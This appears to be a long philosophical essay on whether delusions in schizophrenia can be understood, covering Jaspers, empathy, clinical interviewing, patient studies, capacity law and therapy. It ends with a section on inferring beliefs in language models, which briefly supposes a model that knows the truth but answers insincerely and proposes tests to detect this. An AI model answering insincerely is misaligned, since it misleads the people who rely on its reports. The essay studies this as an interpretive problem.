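The philosopher Mads Henriksen, who examined both this proposal and Campbell's, agrees with Jaspers that ordinary empathy fails with schizophrenic delusions. He thinks we cannot understand them psychologically, by tracing them to motives and desires as we trace jealousy to betrayal. But he thinks we can understand philosophically how the patient's world differs from ours, and how delusions emerge from changes in the patient's experience and sense of self.

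This kind of philosophical understanding is real but limited. It connects several symptoms that otherwise look unrelated, which is a good reason to take it seriously. However, Wittgenstein thought solipsism was a confusion. If he was right, comparing a patient to a solipsist shows us what sort of confusion the patient may be in, but doesn't give us a coherent point of view we could imagine adopting. The comparison also doesn't help us understand DS, who suggested a motive for the supposed impostor and showed no doubt that other people had minds.

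### Suspending the assumption of a shared world

Several philosophers and psychiatrists think that Jaspers failed because he used the wrong kind of empathy. In ordinary empathy, we assume that the other person lives in a world like ours and imagine how we would feel in their place. The psychiatrist Giovanni Stanghellini proposes a "second-order" empathy without this assumption, and the philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe proposes a similar "radical" empathy. Rashed finds two steps in their proposals. First, the clinician suspends the natural attitude, Edmund Husserl's name for our everyday acceptance that the world is real and that we belong in it. Then the clinician stops assuming that the patient shares this background and uses theory to work out what the patient's world is like.

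Rashed illustrates the approach with a patient who asks why there are doorknobs and is not satisfied with any of the usual answers. A toddler who asked this would want to know what doorknobs are for, but the patient already knows that. Most of us experience a doorknob as something to turn, without thinking about it. If the patient's body no longer responds to objects as things to use, a doorknob might seem to be a lump of metal on a door, and its existence might well seem to need a reason.

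This explains the patient's question better than ordinary empathy probably would. Rashed accepts that such theories are compelling but denies that they give anyone empathy. He argues that to experience our own sense of reality as something that could be missing, we would have to step entirely outside our involvement with the world. The philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty argued that nobody can do this, because we are still in the world while we reflect on it. Ratcliffe replies that his method does not require us to step outside entirely. Rashed thinks it does, and concludes that second-order empathy is incoherent.

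This seems too strong. People can notice their sense of reality without leaving the world, for example when it weakens after a night without sleep. Rashed himself makes nearly the same point when he recommends reflecting on sleep deprivation, performance anxiety and psychoactive drugs, because they show us that time, space and our bodies can feel alarmingly different. He calls this an extension of ordinary empathy. Ratcliffe could accept most of it, and much of their disagreement would then be about how large a step the clinician has to take and what to call it.

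Rashed's other objection is moral. Second-order empathy requires a clinician to start from the idea that people with schizophrenia are radically different from everyone else. Its defenders say that this humanises patients by making sense of them, but Rashed answers that a slave owner could understand a slave and still keep him enslaved. People with this diagnosis already suffer from the belief that they are alien. Some want to be recognised as like everybody else, some are proud of being different, and some want more control over how society describes them. Clinicians who assume from the start that these people are different decide for them how they should be seen.

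Spencer and Broome have almost the opposite worry. They think empathy leads clinicians to exaggerate how much of the difference between themselves and the patient they have overcome. They compare psychosis to childbirth because only someone who has been through it can know what it is like. A clinician who claims to know anyway may get it wrong and treat the wrong problem. They also think such a clinician takes over the patient's authority to say what the experience is like, which they call "epistemic co-opting". They quote Stanghellini's claim that "we can understand an author better than the author himself".

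Both objections work well against a clinician who has decided beforehand what the patient's experience must be like, but less well against one who treats a theory about the patient's world as a guess. A clinician who suspects that objects no longer seem usable to a patient can ask, and the patient can say that this is wrong. Spencer and Broome are also too strict when they say that empathy is impossible for anyone without the relevant experience. A man who has never given birth does not know what labour is like, but he can know some of what the mother knows, such as that it hurts, comes in waves and is frightening when something goes wrong.

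### A break in a life

Jaspers's critics usually take him to be describing a single meeting in which a clinician tries and fails to imagine the patient's present experience. *Back to Karl Jaspers' incomprehensibility of schizophrenia* (2026) calls this a frequent reduction of his idea and instead takes a "longitudinal approach", looking at the illness over time. Piedade Neto develops a longitudinal reading at length.

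He finds three senses of incomprehensibility in Jaspers. The first is the failure of empathy when meeting the patient. The second is biographical and depends on Jaspers's distinction between the development of a personality and a process. In a development, each stage of a person's life makes sense in light of earlier ones, even if they go through crises. In a process, the illness breaks these connections. The third is existential, in that nobody can grasp the whole of a person's existence. That is presumably true of healthy people too, so it can't distinguish them from patients.

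Suppose two men become certain that their wives are unfaithful. The first has been insecure since his youth, lost his job last year and has been watching his wife more and more closely. The second was trusting and contented until one week in May, when the colour of a passing car made him certain that she had a lover. If we met them in June, they might be equally convinced and equally hard to argue with. We would need to know their histories to see that the first man's jealousy could be a development, whereas the second man's looks like a process.

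The biographical reading should supplement the usual one. According to *How “mood‐incongruent psychosis” was included under affective disorders in the DSM‐III*, Jaspers thought that schizophrenia was un-understandable even at a single moment, whereas in mood disorders a clinician reached something un-understandable only by following the symptoms over time. Piedade Neto can accept this because he keeps the failure of empathy as one of his three senses.

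His reading does change what counts as evidence. An hour of failed empathy is little evidence of a break in the patient's life, and a clinician would have to talk to the patient's family and find out what happened before the illness. Jaspers himself wrote that we should suspect an un-understandable symptom when our understanding fails even though we know the person extremely well. But showing that a delusion has no connection to the patient's earlier life is difficult. Without a careful history, the woman who searched her light fittings for cameras would have seemed to have a sudden and inexplicable delusion.

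### How well clinicians agree

If some delusions were beyond understanding, we might expect trained clinicians to agree about which ones they were. Researchers have tested something close to this by asking clinicians which delusions are "bizarre", since American diagnostic manuals have defined bizarre delusions partly as ones that are not understandable. The distinction used to affect diagnosis, because the fourth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's manual normally required two characteristic symptoms for schizophrenia, but only one if it was a bizarre delusion.

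Psychiatrists have often agreed poorly about which delusions are bizarre. In 1995 Ramin Mojtabai and Robert Nicholson reported a study in which 50 senior American psychiatrists tried to separate bizarre delusions from others. Their agreement was about 0.4, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If two psychiatrists each called half of a set of delusions bizarre, a score of 0.4 would mean that they agreed on about 70% of them, compared with 50% by chance. Michel Cermolacce, Louis Sass and Josef Parnas reviewed the research on bizarre delusions in 2010 and argued that definitions based on impossible content miss the changes in experience that make these delusions distinctive.

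The fifth edition of the manual, in 2013, removed the special rule, so a bizarre delusion now counts as one symptom like any other. Piedade Neto notes that recent manuals have also stopped giving special weight to the "first-rank symptoms" of schizophrenia because they were not sensitive or specific enough. Jaspers's successor Kurt Schneider drew up the list of these symptoms, which includes made actions. But the fifth edition kept the category of bizarre delusions and the phrase about what a patient's peers can understand.

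These results don't directly refute Jaspers, because psychiatrists who rate a delusion as bizarre are mostly judging whether its content is possible. Wendler and Fuchs complain that this focus on content leaves out what Jaspers cared about. Two psychiatrists could disagree about whether it is bizarre to think that the neighbours are reading one's mind with a machine, and still agree that they can't see how the person came to believe it. To test Jaspers's claim, researchers would have to give clinicians full life histories and ask them whether they could see how the delusion arose.

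Whether a patient's life contains a sudden break is a question about the patient, so disagreement among clinicians would not prove that it has no answer. Doctors also disagree sometimes about whether an X-ray shows a fracture, but the bone is still either broken or not.

A clinician's failure to understand a patient doesn't show that nobody could. Stanghellini points out that the clinician's own resistance may be the cause. Jaspers knew this, and wrote that how much investigators understand depends on their human stature, which they could enlarge by reading writers such as Shakespeare and Dostoevsky. But he still thought that delusions proper were un-understandable by their nature. The psychiatrist Markus Heinimaa, whose work Rashed discusses, distinguishes not understanding something from understanding that there is nothing to understand. Jaspers claimed the second, but a clinician's failure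 is evidence only of the first. Germán Berrios adds that a delusion which is incomprehensible today may become comprehensible as psychology improves.

A delusion is therefore "un-understandable" in the way that a shelf is "out of reach", which depends on who is reaching as well as how high the shelf is. Whether a clinician can empathise with a patient depends on what has happened to the patient, what the clinician has lived through, and what the patient has been able to tell her. Some delusions may be beyond anyone's empathy, but we couldn't establish this from the failures so far.

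## How a clinician can establish what a patient means

A clinician who cannot imagine a patient's state of mind can still ask what the patient is claiming. Unlike Davidson's interpreter, she usually shares the patient's language and can ask questions in it. But a question helps her only if she would expect different answers under different interpretations of the patient's words.

Suppose a man tells a psychiatrist, "My wife has been replaced." He may mean that an impostor is living in his house, but he could also mean several other things.

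| Question | Answer that fits an impostor | Competing reading, and an answer that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| Whom are you talking about? | He distinguishes the woman at home from the woman he married. | His wife has changed: he talks about one woman throughout. |
| What follows if you are right? | His real wife must be somewhere else. | It is a figure of speech: his marriage has gone cold, and nobody is missing. |
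| What would show that you were wrong? | A fingerprint, or a memory that only his wife could have. | He is reporting a feeling: no fingerprint could show that she doesn't feel strange to him. |
| What have you done about it? | He has changed the locks, or can say what stopped him. | He says it without believing it: he has done nothing and sees nothing to do. |
| When did it start? | He names the day of the switch. | He is describing a real change: it started with her stroke. |
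| Does anyone else you know talk this way? | No, and nobody believes him. | It is a religious or local idiom: his church says this of every convert. |

A psychiatrist can't establish what a patient means from a single answer. A man who says an impostor has replaced a relative, but has done nothing about it, may be apathetic or afraid of what the impostor would do. The psychiatrist needs an interpretation that fits most of his answers, including some he gave before she thought of it.

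The order of the questions matters too. "Do you think she is an impostor?" introduces a word the man hasn't used, and a tired or obliging patient may agree to it. "Tell me more about that" is safer to say first. A patient may also refuse to answer, which doesn't show that he has no reasons for his belief. The philosopher Jeppsson (2021) points out in *Psychosis and Intelligibility* that someone who fears a conspiracy may suspect the questioner of being part of it.

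Jaspers thought that clinicians reach a patient's experience by empathy and "not by any intellectual effort". Maile (2024), in *Open-mindedness and phenomenological psychopathology*, disagrees and argues that the psychiatric interview is a form of inquiry, so clinicians need to learn how to question, listen and reflect. This seems right at least for finding out what a patient is claiming, since the questions in the table require no special talent for empathy, though they do require follow-up. *Phenomenology of Subjective Anomalous Experiences in People with Schizophrenia* notes that a clinician can complete a checklist without understanding how the patient perceives reality.

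### The woman who searched her light fittings

The woman in Kendler and Campbell's example who thought an electrician had hidden cameras in her flat came to an emergency room with a one-day history of "bizarre hallucinations and delusions". The questions in the table give a much clearer picture. She was talking about a real man, who had come to repair a faulty switch. If he had installed cameras, someone could find them, so she fetched a ladder from the basement and checked all the light fittings. Her search makes it very unlikely that "someone is watching me" was a figure of speech for feeling criticised after the fight with her boyfriend. It also shows that she believed she was being watched.

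The most useful question is when each experience or belief started. The voices came first, and the cameras were her explanation of how the voices knew what she was doing. If she had become certain about the cameras before she heard any voices, the clinician would have to find another explanation for her belief in the cameras.

Kendler and Campbell conclude that her beliefs were neither bizarre nor irrational. They are right that the beliefs were not bizarre, as the American diagnostic manual defines the term, because hidden cameras are an ordinary, if unlikely, way of spying on someone. Her beliefs were the same after the doctor took her history, but the doctor now knew how she had arrived at them.

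It is less clear that she was rational throughout. When she found no cameras, she decided they must be in places she couldn't reach. Suppose she had thought there was a 50% chance of cameras, and that a search like hers would find them 80% of the time. An empty search should then have lowered the probability to about 17%. Cameras also explain only half of what puzzled her. They would let someone see that the potatoes were dirty, but she would have needed hidden loudspeakers to hear the complaint.

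The history provides no evidence that the cameras existed. Her main reason for believing in them was that the voices knew what she was doing, and the voices were hallucinations. An electrician had been in her house, but that is true of many people, so it adds very little. The belief could still have been true by coincidence, and someone could have checked by looking in the places she couldn't reach.

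### What patients say about how their delusions began

Researchers have asked larger groups of patients where their delusions came from. Hayashi, Igarashi and Harima (2021), in *Delusion progression process from the perspective of patients with psychoses*, interviewed 108 people at a psychiatric hospital in Tokyo. All had a persisting delusion and a diagnosis of schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder, which combines psychosis with episodes of disturbed mood. The interviewers asked about four experiences that they took from Jaspers's account of primary delusions:

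- seeing a special meaning in something real
- recalling a memory that seems to confirm the delusion
- a vague, ominous sense that something is about to happen
- a sudden conviction that arrives without any perception or memory to prompt it.

Of the 108 patients, 93% gave at least one of these as an origin of their delusions. Sudden convictions tended to go with delusions of grandeur, while special meanings and ominous moods tended to go with delusions of persecution.

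The figure of 93% seems to support Jaspers. But after asking patients where their delusions came from, the interviewers asked how far each of these four experiences explained them, which may have prompted some of the answers. They also did not count hallucinations as origins, because Jaspers had not considered them primary. If the woman with the cameras had told them about her voices, they would not have counted the voices as an origin of her delusion. The patients had fallen ill almost 24 years earlier on average, but the interview concentrated on the previous three months, so their answers may be better evidence of what sustains a delusion than of what started it.

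Open-ended interviews are less likely to suggest answers to the patient, but they reach fewer people. For *Uncovering the realities of delusional experience in schizophrenia*, Feyaerts and colleagues (2021) interviewed 18 adults from two psychiatric hospital services in Belgium who had a schizophrenia-spectrum diagnosis and had experienced delusions at least a year before. They asked what the delusional reality had been like and how the participants regarded it, then analysed each account in detail. Many participants described a change in the whole world rather than one strange belief. Things could seem more or less real than usual, and participants were often aware that delusional reality differed from ordinary reality.

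Clinicians can therefore also ask whether the patient takes the impostor to be real in the same way as the chair he is sitting on. If he says no, his claim may still have its ordinary content, but he may not hold it the way he holds his other beliefs. That could help to explain double bookkeeping, which Stephensen, Urfer-Parnas and Parnas studied in 25 patients (*Double bookkeeping in schizophrenia spectrum disorder*, 2023).

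Other studies relate delusions to the patient's life. All but one participant in *Positive symptoms and their associations with life and trauma events*, a study of young adults at a first-episode psychosis clinic, could name a specific context in which their episode began, and most named trauma or other life events. In *Subjective experience and meaning of delusions in psychosis*, Ritunnano, Kleinman and colleagues (2022) combined 24 qualitative studies of 373 people and found intense emotion, doubt about oneself and a search for meaning and belonging across many kinds of delusion. Most of these studies took place in rich Western countries, so they are a poor guide to how people elsewhere describe such experiences.

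These studies show that patients can often describe in detail how their ideas developed. Their accounts are valuable because the patient is often the only witness. But people who know they became ill naturally look for a reason, and can usually find something bad that happened beforehand. Without a comparison group, the studies can't show that these events caused the delusions.

Jeppsson's account of her own psychosis adds a case that would mislead a clinician who asked only what would count against the patient's claim. At one point her experiences alternated between normal and bizarre, and she didn't know which to trust. Her psychiatrist argued that she should trust the normal ones, but to Jeppsson, every argument he gave assumed that normal experiences were the accurate ones, which was what she doubted.

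A clinician could easily have recorded that Jeppsson was impervious to evidence. But she understood the arguments and had an objection that philosophers who discuss scepticism take seriously. To distinguish her from a patient who simply ignores evidence, the clinician would have to ask why it didn't persuade her. Jeppsson, who is a philosopher, suggests that other patients may face the same problem without being able to put it this way, but she warns that she is only one person and that others may experience psychosis differently.

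### Metaphor, religion and what other people believe

*Delusion as embodied emotion* (Ritunnano, Littlemore and colleagues, 2026) examines the language of ten adults in the UK who were being treated for a first episode of psychosis. Over 33 sessions, the participants told their life stories and answered detailed questions about how the world had seemed to them. The researchers then compared the life stories with the delusions.

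One participant, Adam, had been bullied constantly at school and had wanted to hurt his bullies. Years later, after a difficult relationship, thoughts of violence returned more strongly, with sudden heat and sweating. He now believed that unseen agents running a simulation had implanted the thoughts. He also felt that messages through the television were giving him a "bad mission", though he hadn't worked out what it was. Ritunnano and colleagues suggest that his anger had come back without anyone to be angry with, and that his bodily readiness to attack became the idea of a mission. They call this metonymy, in which one thing stands for another closely connected with it, as when we say the kettle is boiling and mean the water.

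This is a plausible account of where Adam's idea came from, but it doesn't show that by "I have a mission" he meant "I am angry". If he had meant that, he would not have been trying to find out what the mission was. The University of Birmingham's *Psychosis patients ‘living in metaphor’* describes people with delusions as living in metaphor. That phrase is apt if it means that metaphors shape what patients come to believe, but misleading if it suggests that patients are speaking figuratively. A clinician who took Adam to be speaking figuratively might miss the danger in a mission that he linked to his thoughts of killing.

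Religious language needs the same care. Another participant, Sally, turned to spirituality after a break-up and felt safer believing she had spirit guides. She came to believe that she was "a vessel of God" and walked barefoot until it became dangerous. Many religious people call themselves vessels of God, meaning that they try to do God's will. To find out whether Sally meant more than this, a clinician could ask her whether other believers were vessels too, and whether God would protect her from broken glass. The clinician should not assume that a church has taught the patient what the words mean. Nine of the ten participants had grandiose or religious delusions, but only two were Christian, and six had no religion.

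Other people's beliefs matter for diagnosis as well as for meaning, because psychiatrists do not count a belief as a delusion if the patient's culture accepts it. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, argue that a belief's content alone is becoming a poorer sign of delusion, as communities of belief multiply and it becomes harder to say what a culture accepts. They cite polling in which about 10% of adults believed that AI was already conscious. A psychiatrist therefore learns little from the fact that a patient believes this, and would need to know how he came to believe it and how it affects his life. The argument is weaker for Capgras delusion, since there is no sign that a growing community shares DS's belief in an impostor.

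### Understanding a patient without agreeing

A clinician can discuss a delusion in the patient's terms without endorsing it, though some may worry that they can't. When a doctor says, "So you think the cameras are in the places you couldn't reach", she is reporting the patient's belief, and she can add that she doesn't think there are any cameras. If the patient knows she has understood him, he can at least tell that they disagree about the cameras and not about what he said.

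Understanding what a patient says also doesn't settle whether he can make a particular decision. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets the test. A person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do any one of four things:

- understand the relevant information
- retain it for long enough to decide
- use or weigh it in making the decision
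- communicate the decision.

Suppose the woman with the cameras refuses medication for her voices. She may be able to explain what the drug is for and what its side effects are, and say she would rather wait a week to see whether the voices stop. She could then have capacity despite her belief about the cameras, even if waiting were unwise, because the Act does not treat an unwise decision as proof of incapacity. If she refused because she thought the electrician had paid the doctor to drug her, she might still understand and remember everything the doctor had said, but the delusion would prevent her from weighing it. Her account of the cameras could be equally clear in both cases.

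The High Court dealt with a real example in the 1993 case *Re C*. C was a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia, detained in a high-security hospital, who had the delusion that he had enjoyed a great international career in medicine. He developed gangrene in his foot, and a surgeon thought he would probably die without an amputation below the knee, but C refused it. The judge found that he had understood and retained the advice, believed it in his own way, and made a clear choice. The court ordered the hospital not to amputate without his consent.

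All ten participants in the 2026 study of patients' experiences by Ritunnano and colleagues were formally assessed as able to consent to research, and six had active delusions at the time. This shows that someone can have active delusions and still have the capacity to consent to research. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers admitted only people who had that capacity.

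### Hearing too little and hearing too much

In *On Madness* (2022), the philosopher and clinical psychologist Richard Gipps describes two opposite ways of avoiding the difficulty of psychosis. One, which he associates with biomedical psychiatry, is to treat the patient as a broken mechanism until the medication works. The other, which he thinks is more typical of clinical psychology, is to assume that speech that seems to have lost its meaning always has an underlying sense.

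Jeppsson discusses *Faces in the Water*, an autobiographical novel by Janet Frame, who was a patient in a New Zealand mental hospital in the 1950s. Frame heard there that people in the worst ward were too insane to notice how badly they lived, and she believed it until staff moved her to that ward. Jeppsson also warns that staff may take a patient's objection for a symptom. A patient who complains that the nurses are stealing her thoughts could have a delusion, but she could also mean that her tablets make it hard to think. If the trouble started on the day her doctor doubled the dose, the doctor has a good reason to consider that she means the tablets.

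Jeppsson argues that when we don't understand someone, we should assume that we could if we knew more. We do this with healthy people all the time. Someone who sees a woman walking slowly across a field and laying down small sticks may not know that she is training a dog to follow a scent, but he assumes that she has a reason. Kennett, in *Striving to Make Sense*, calls this assumption a duty of respect towards people with psychosis.

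Gipps worries that clinicians can go too far in looking for a hidden sense in what patients say. In an interview with Aftab, in *Whereof One Cannot Speak*, he recalls an Australian newspaper's report that more than 30,000 pigs were floating down a river. The farmer had said "30 sows and pigs". Someone who looks for a mistake in the report can work out what the farmer meant. Gipps thinks that looking for a similar mistake in acutely psychotic speech can misrepresent the psychosis, because people can feel strongly that they mean something when they mean nothing definite. He allows that we may understand such patients in other ways, for example by seeing what comfort an unemployed and jilted cobbler gets from believing that he is the King of France.

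This is a useful warning about disorganised speech, but Gipps applies it to delusions in general. He treats "I didn't get what you meant" and "I just don't see how she could think that" as signs of the same failure. Yet most people know what DS meant, even though they can't see how he could go on thinking that his father was an impostor. Gipps himself says that accurate paraphrase shows this sort of understanding, and DS is easy to paraphrase.

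A clinician can also use paraphrase to check that she isn't reading too much into a confusing remark. When she thinks she understands it, she can put it in her own words, work out what the patient should say next if she is right, and then ask. She can ask again a few days later, or have a colleague interpret a transcript without hearing her theory. If the answers don't fit, she should write down the patient's exact words and record that she couldn't establish what they meant. If she records a neat interpretation instead, the next doctor may attribute to the patient a belief the patient never had.

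### Therapies that engage with what patients believe

Cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis depends on the therapist correctly understanding what the patient means. A therapist who mistook the woman's talk of cameras for a metaphor about her boyfriend would have no reason to discuss the empty light fittings with her. The therapy also encourages patients to compare their thinking with other people's, and Jeppsson reports that patients improve when they find they are less odd than they had thought.

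The average benefits are mostly small to medium, as Flores acknowledges. By convention, a small effect is about 0.2 standard deviations and a medium one about 0.5. If patients' scores follow a bell curve, between 58% and 69% of treated patients would do better than the average patient in the comparison group. If the therapy had no effect, 50% would. Ritunnano and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the therapy's effectiveness outside trials was still debated.

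Newer programmes still train patients to weigh evidence. *Application of a cognitive-structure framework-based scenario-based education programme in schizophrenia patients* reports a randomised trial in which patients worked through scenarios such as "the needle in the pillow", receiving the relevant information bit by bit. Their delusional symptoms fell significantly more than the control group's, but a statistically significant difference can still be small, and a single trial needs repeating.

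Even a large improvement would not prove that the therapist had understood the patient correctly, since patients may benefit from regular attention whatever they discuss. To test whether the content matters, researchers could compare therapy about the patient's own delusion with equally long and friendly therapy about somebody else's.

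## What systematically wrong outputs show about a system's beliefs

A clinician can assume that a patient learned English from other people and uses "yes" to agree, but an interpreter can assume much less about an AI system. Suppose a language model, an AI system trained to predict and produce text, answers 20 yes-or-no questions about whether one city is north of another. The right answer is "yes" to ten of them and "no" to the other ten, and the model gets all 20 wrong. For example, it answers "no" when we ask whether Oslo is north of Rome, and "yes" when we ask whether Cairo is north of London.

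A system that guessed would get all 20 yes-or-no questions wrong about once in a million trials (1 in 2²⁰), and one that always answered "no" would get only ten wrong. If we reversed each of the system's answers, all 20 would be right, so something in the system must distinguish the true answers from the false ones. This reasoning assumes that we chose the questions before seeing the answers, because anyone could pick 20 wrong answers out of a few thousand guesses.

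The model need not have worked out the truth itself. If someone who knew geography had filled its training text with the opposite of every fact, the model could have learned the 20 falsehoods from that text, much as the people of Gullible learned theirs from the tourists. Its answers would then track the truth only because that person knew the facts.

### Three explanations of the same answers

At least three explanations fit the 20 answers:

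- **False beliefs.** The model believes that Oslo is south of Rome, and says so.
- **Swapped words.** It believes that Oslo is north of Rome, but uses "no" to agree and "yes" to disagree.
- **Insincerity.** It believes that Oslo is north of Rome and uses the words normally, but does not assert what it believes. Its instructions may tell it to play a character who is always wrong, for example.

An interpreter who maximised agreement would choose the explanation that the words are swapped, because it makes all 20 answers true. But the other explanations fit the answers equally well, so she needs more evidence.

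| Test | False beliefs | Swapped words | Insincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which is further north, Oslo or Rome?" | "Rome" | "Oslo" | "Rome", if it is still giving wrong answers |
| "Is it true both that Oslo is north of Rome and that Cairo is north of London?" | "No" | "Yes" | "Yes", if it is still giving wrong answers |
| Steer a simulated plane from Rome to Oslo | It heads south | It heads north | It heads north, if it is trying to arrive |
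| Offer a reward for correct answers | No change | No change | It may start answering correctly |

A model that holds false beliefs but reasons consistently gets the question about both pairs of cities right. If it believes that Oslo is not north of Rome, it should reject the combined claim, which is in fact false. A model that knows the truth but reverses every answer gets the question wrong. So if a system is wrong about every question we can build with "and", we can't explain its answers by supposing all three of the following: that it sincerely holds false beliefs, reasons consistently and uses its words normally.

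The tests don't cover every possibility. A model that used "north" to mean south would answer both questions the same way as a model with false beliefs. It could still steer the plane to Oslo, though it would describe its heading as south.

If a model's errors were random, so that it got ten questions right and ten wrong, we'd have no reason to think it could tell the answers apart, and reversing its answers wouldn't help. It would also probably change some answers if we reworded the questions. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) suggests in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a system which stably gives the same wrong answer has a false belief, while one whose answer depends on the wording has no stable belief. He compares the unstable cases to people who, on Schwitzgebel's account, only partly believe something. But stability alone wouldn't tell us which explanation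 of the 20 answers is right, because a model that had swapped its words could be just as stable.

### Reversing the goal and the reasoning together

Two researchers proved a related result about what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who tries to work out an agent's preferences from its behaviour without knowing how rational it is. They use three terms:

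- A **policy** specifies what the agent does in every situation.
- A **reward function** assigns each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the agent values it.
- A **planner** turns a reward function into a policy. It includes all the agent's reasoning, with its biases and mistakes.

The observer knows the whole policy and has to work out which planner and reward function produced it. But every reward function fits every policy, because a planner could produce that policy whatever the reward function is.

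Suppose a woman always chooses tea over coffee. She may value tea at 1 and coffee at −1, and choose whatever she values most. Or she may value tea at −1 and coffee at 1, and choose whatever she values least. Both descriptions predict that she will choose tea every time, so we can't tell which is correct by watching her for longer.

The same reversal works for any agent. If planner *p* turns reward function *R* into a policy, we can write that policy as *p*(*R*). Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner −*p* as the one that treats any reward function as *p* would treat its negative, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). If we also reverse the reward function, the two minus signs cancel:

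(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*)

By Armstrong and Mindermann's measure, the hypothesis that the woman wants tea and gets it is not much simpler than the reverse, that she wants to avoid tea and acts against her own wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Adding a short instruction that flips both parts turns a program for either pair into a program for the other, so the shortest programs for the two pairs must be close in length.

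Simplicity may even favour absurd descriptions. One is that the woman wants nothing and has a planner that produces her policy regardless. This is hardly more complicated than the policy itself, and no description that generates the policy can be much simpler than the policy. A realistic description has to specify her biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that realistic descriptions are therefore more complicated. They admit that someone could design a programming language in which the right description was the shortest, and they claim their results only for reasonable languages.

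Still, people often agree about what others want and when they are irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they could not have learned these from observation alone. This supports Davidson's view that an interpreter needs some assumption in addition to the evidence, but it doesn't show that the assumption must be his principle of charity, or that it must be true.

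The result doesn't apply directly to beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann mention false beliefs as one source of systematic irrationality, but their formal model doesn't represent them separately. Still, the 20 answers raise a similar problem, because reversing both the beliefs and the reporting leaves the answers unchanged. They could come from false beliefs reported honestly or from true beliefs reported in reverse.

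Beliefs are in some respects easier to identify than preferences. If a woman prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the reverse ranking is just as consistent. But if we reverse all of someone's beliefs, the result will usually be inconsistent, as we saw with the question about both pairs of cities. An interpreter could restore consistency by supposing that the model uses "and" to mean "or", but she would be changing one translation after another to save her hypothesis. Beliefs also depend on evidence in a way that a taste for tea doesn't. If the claim that Oslo is north of Rome appeared thousands of times in a model's training text and the opposite claim never did, we have some reason to think that the model didn't learn the opposite.

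Armstrong and Mindermann's observer also sees only behaviour. Researchers can examine a language model's internals as well, and may find that two models produce the same answers in different ways.

### Four criteria for a belief inside a language model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose that researchers look for an internal representation of truth. This would be some feature of a model's internal activity that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. Researchers often search for such features with a probe, a simple classifier that they train to read information from the model's internal activity. Herrmann and Levinstein give four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

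- **Accuracy.** The beliefs that researchers read from it are mostly true, on subjects where the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** The beliefs are roughly consistent and don't change when a sentence is rephrased. The method of reading them also works for combinations of sentences, such as those joined by "and".
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading the beliefs works across different subjects.
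- **Use.** The model relies on the representation when it produces text.

One example of use is a model that recommends taking an umbrella on a rainy day. If researchers shift its internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, they have evidence that the model was using that representation.

No criterion is enough by itself. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested other researchers' probes for detecting whether a model took a sentence to be true. The probes were more than 80% accurate on a set of common facts with no negative sentences, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% after Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had evidently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but wasn't truth.

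The accuracy criterion seems to rule out beliefs in a system that is mostly wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein connect the criterion with the principle of charity, but their main reason is practical. They want beliefs to explain why language models perform well, which true beliefs do better than false ones. They considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training, but rejected this because reasonableness is harder to test. They make a partial exception for models trained on specially made text, whose beliefs might not be accurate at all.

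This reason for the criterion leaves out the failures that beliefs explain. If the model steers its plane south and never reaches Oslo, a false belief about where Oslo is would explain the failure well. Herrmann and Levinstein themselves treat finding systematically false beliefs as a later step, once researchers can reliably find true ones.

A probe's accuracy can also be misleading when a system is wrong about everything. Suppose a model's internal activity marked every falsehood as true and every truth as false. A probe trained on correctly labelled sentences could still separate truths from falsehoods perfectly, because it would learn to label as "true" whatever the model marked as false. Researchers would then credit the model with true beliefs when all its beliefs were false.

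Researchers can avoid this mistake if the model is right about other subjects. They could train the probe on sentences about arithmetic and animals, say, then apply it to the sentences about cities. If the probe classified "Oslo is north of Rome" as false, that would suggest the model has a false belief. If it classified the sentence as true, the model has probably swapped its words or is answering insincerely. We interpret DS in much the same way, by relying on how he uses "father" and "impostor" when he isn't talking about his parents.

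This method assumes the model represents truth in the same way on every subject, which is why uniformity matters. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against this assumption from other researchers, who found that truth seemed to correspond to different patterns of activity in positive and negative sentences, even when both were about cities.

### Whether one belief predicts many decisions

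We can also ask whether a model's outputs fit together as they would if it had a belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this with nine language models and three kinds of question:

- Does this patient have chronic kidney disease?
- Is this player in a game of Werewolf secretly a werewolf? (The other players have to work out who the werewolves are.)
- In this social science experiment, which of two conditions produced the higher average result?

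They used 500 cases of each kind and asked for 16 outputs per case. Three were judgements of probability, such as a number between 0 and 1. The other 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease. Some of these put the same choice in different ways. For example, a model might have to recommend screening if the probability of disease was at least one third, or decide whether to accept a bet that gained two points if the patient had the disease and lost one if not. Someone who wants the most points on average should use the same one-third threshold for the bet.

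For each case, Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number between 0 and 1 from some of a model's outputs, treated it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the model's other outputs. They chose a mathematical form in which a higher degree of belief makes a "yes" decision more likely. Without a restriction like this, a single number could encode any behaviour.

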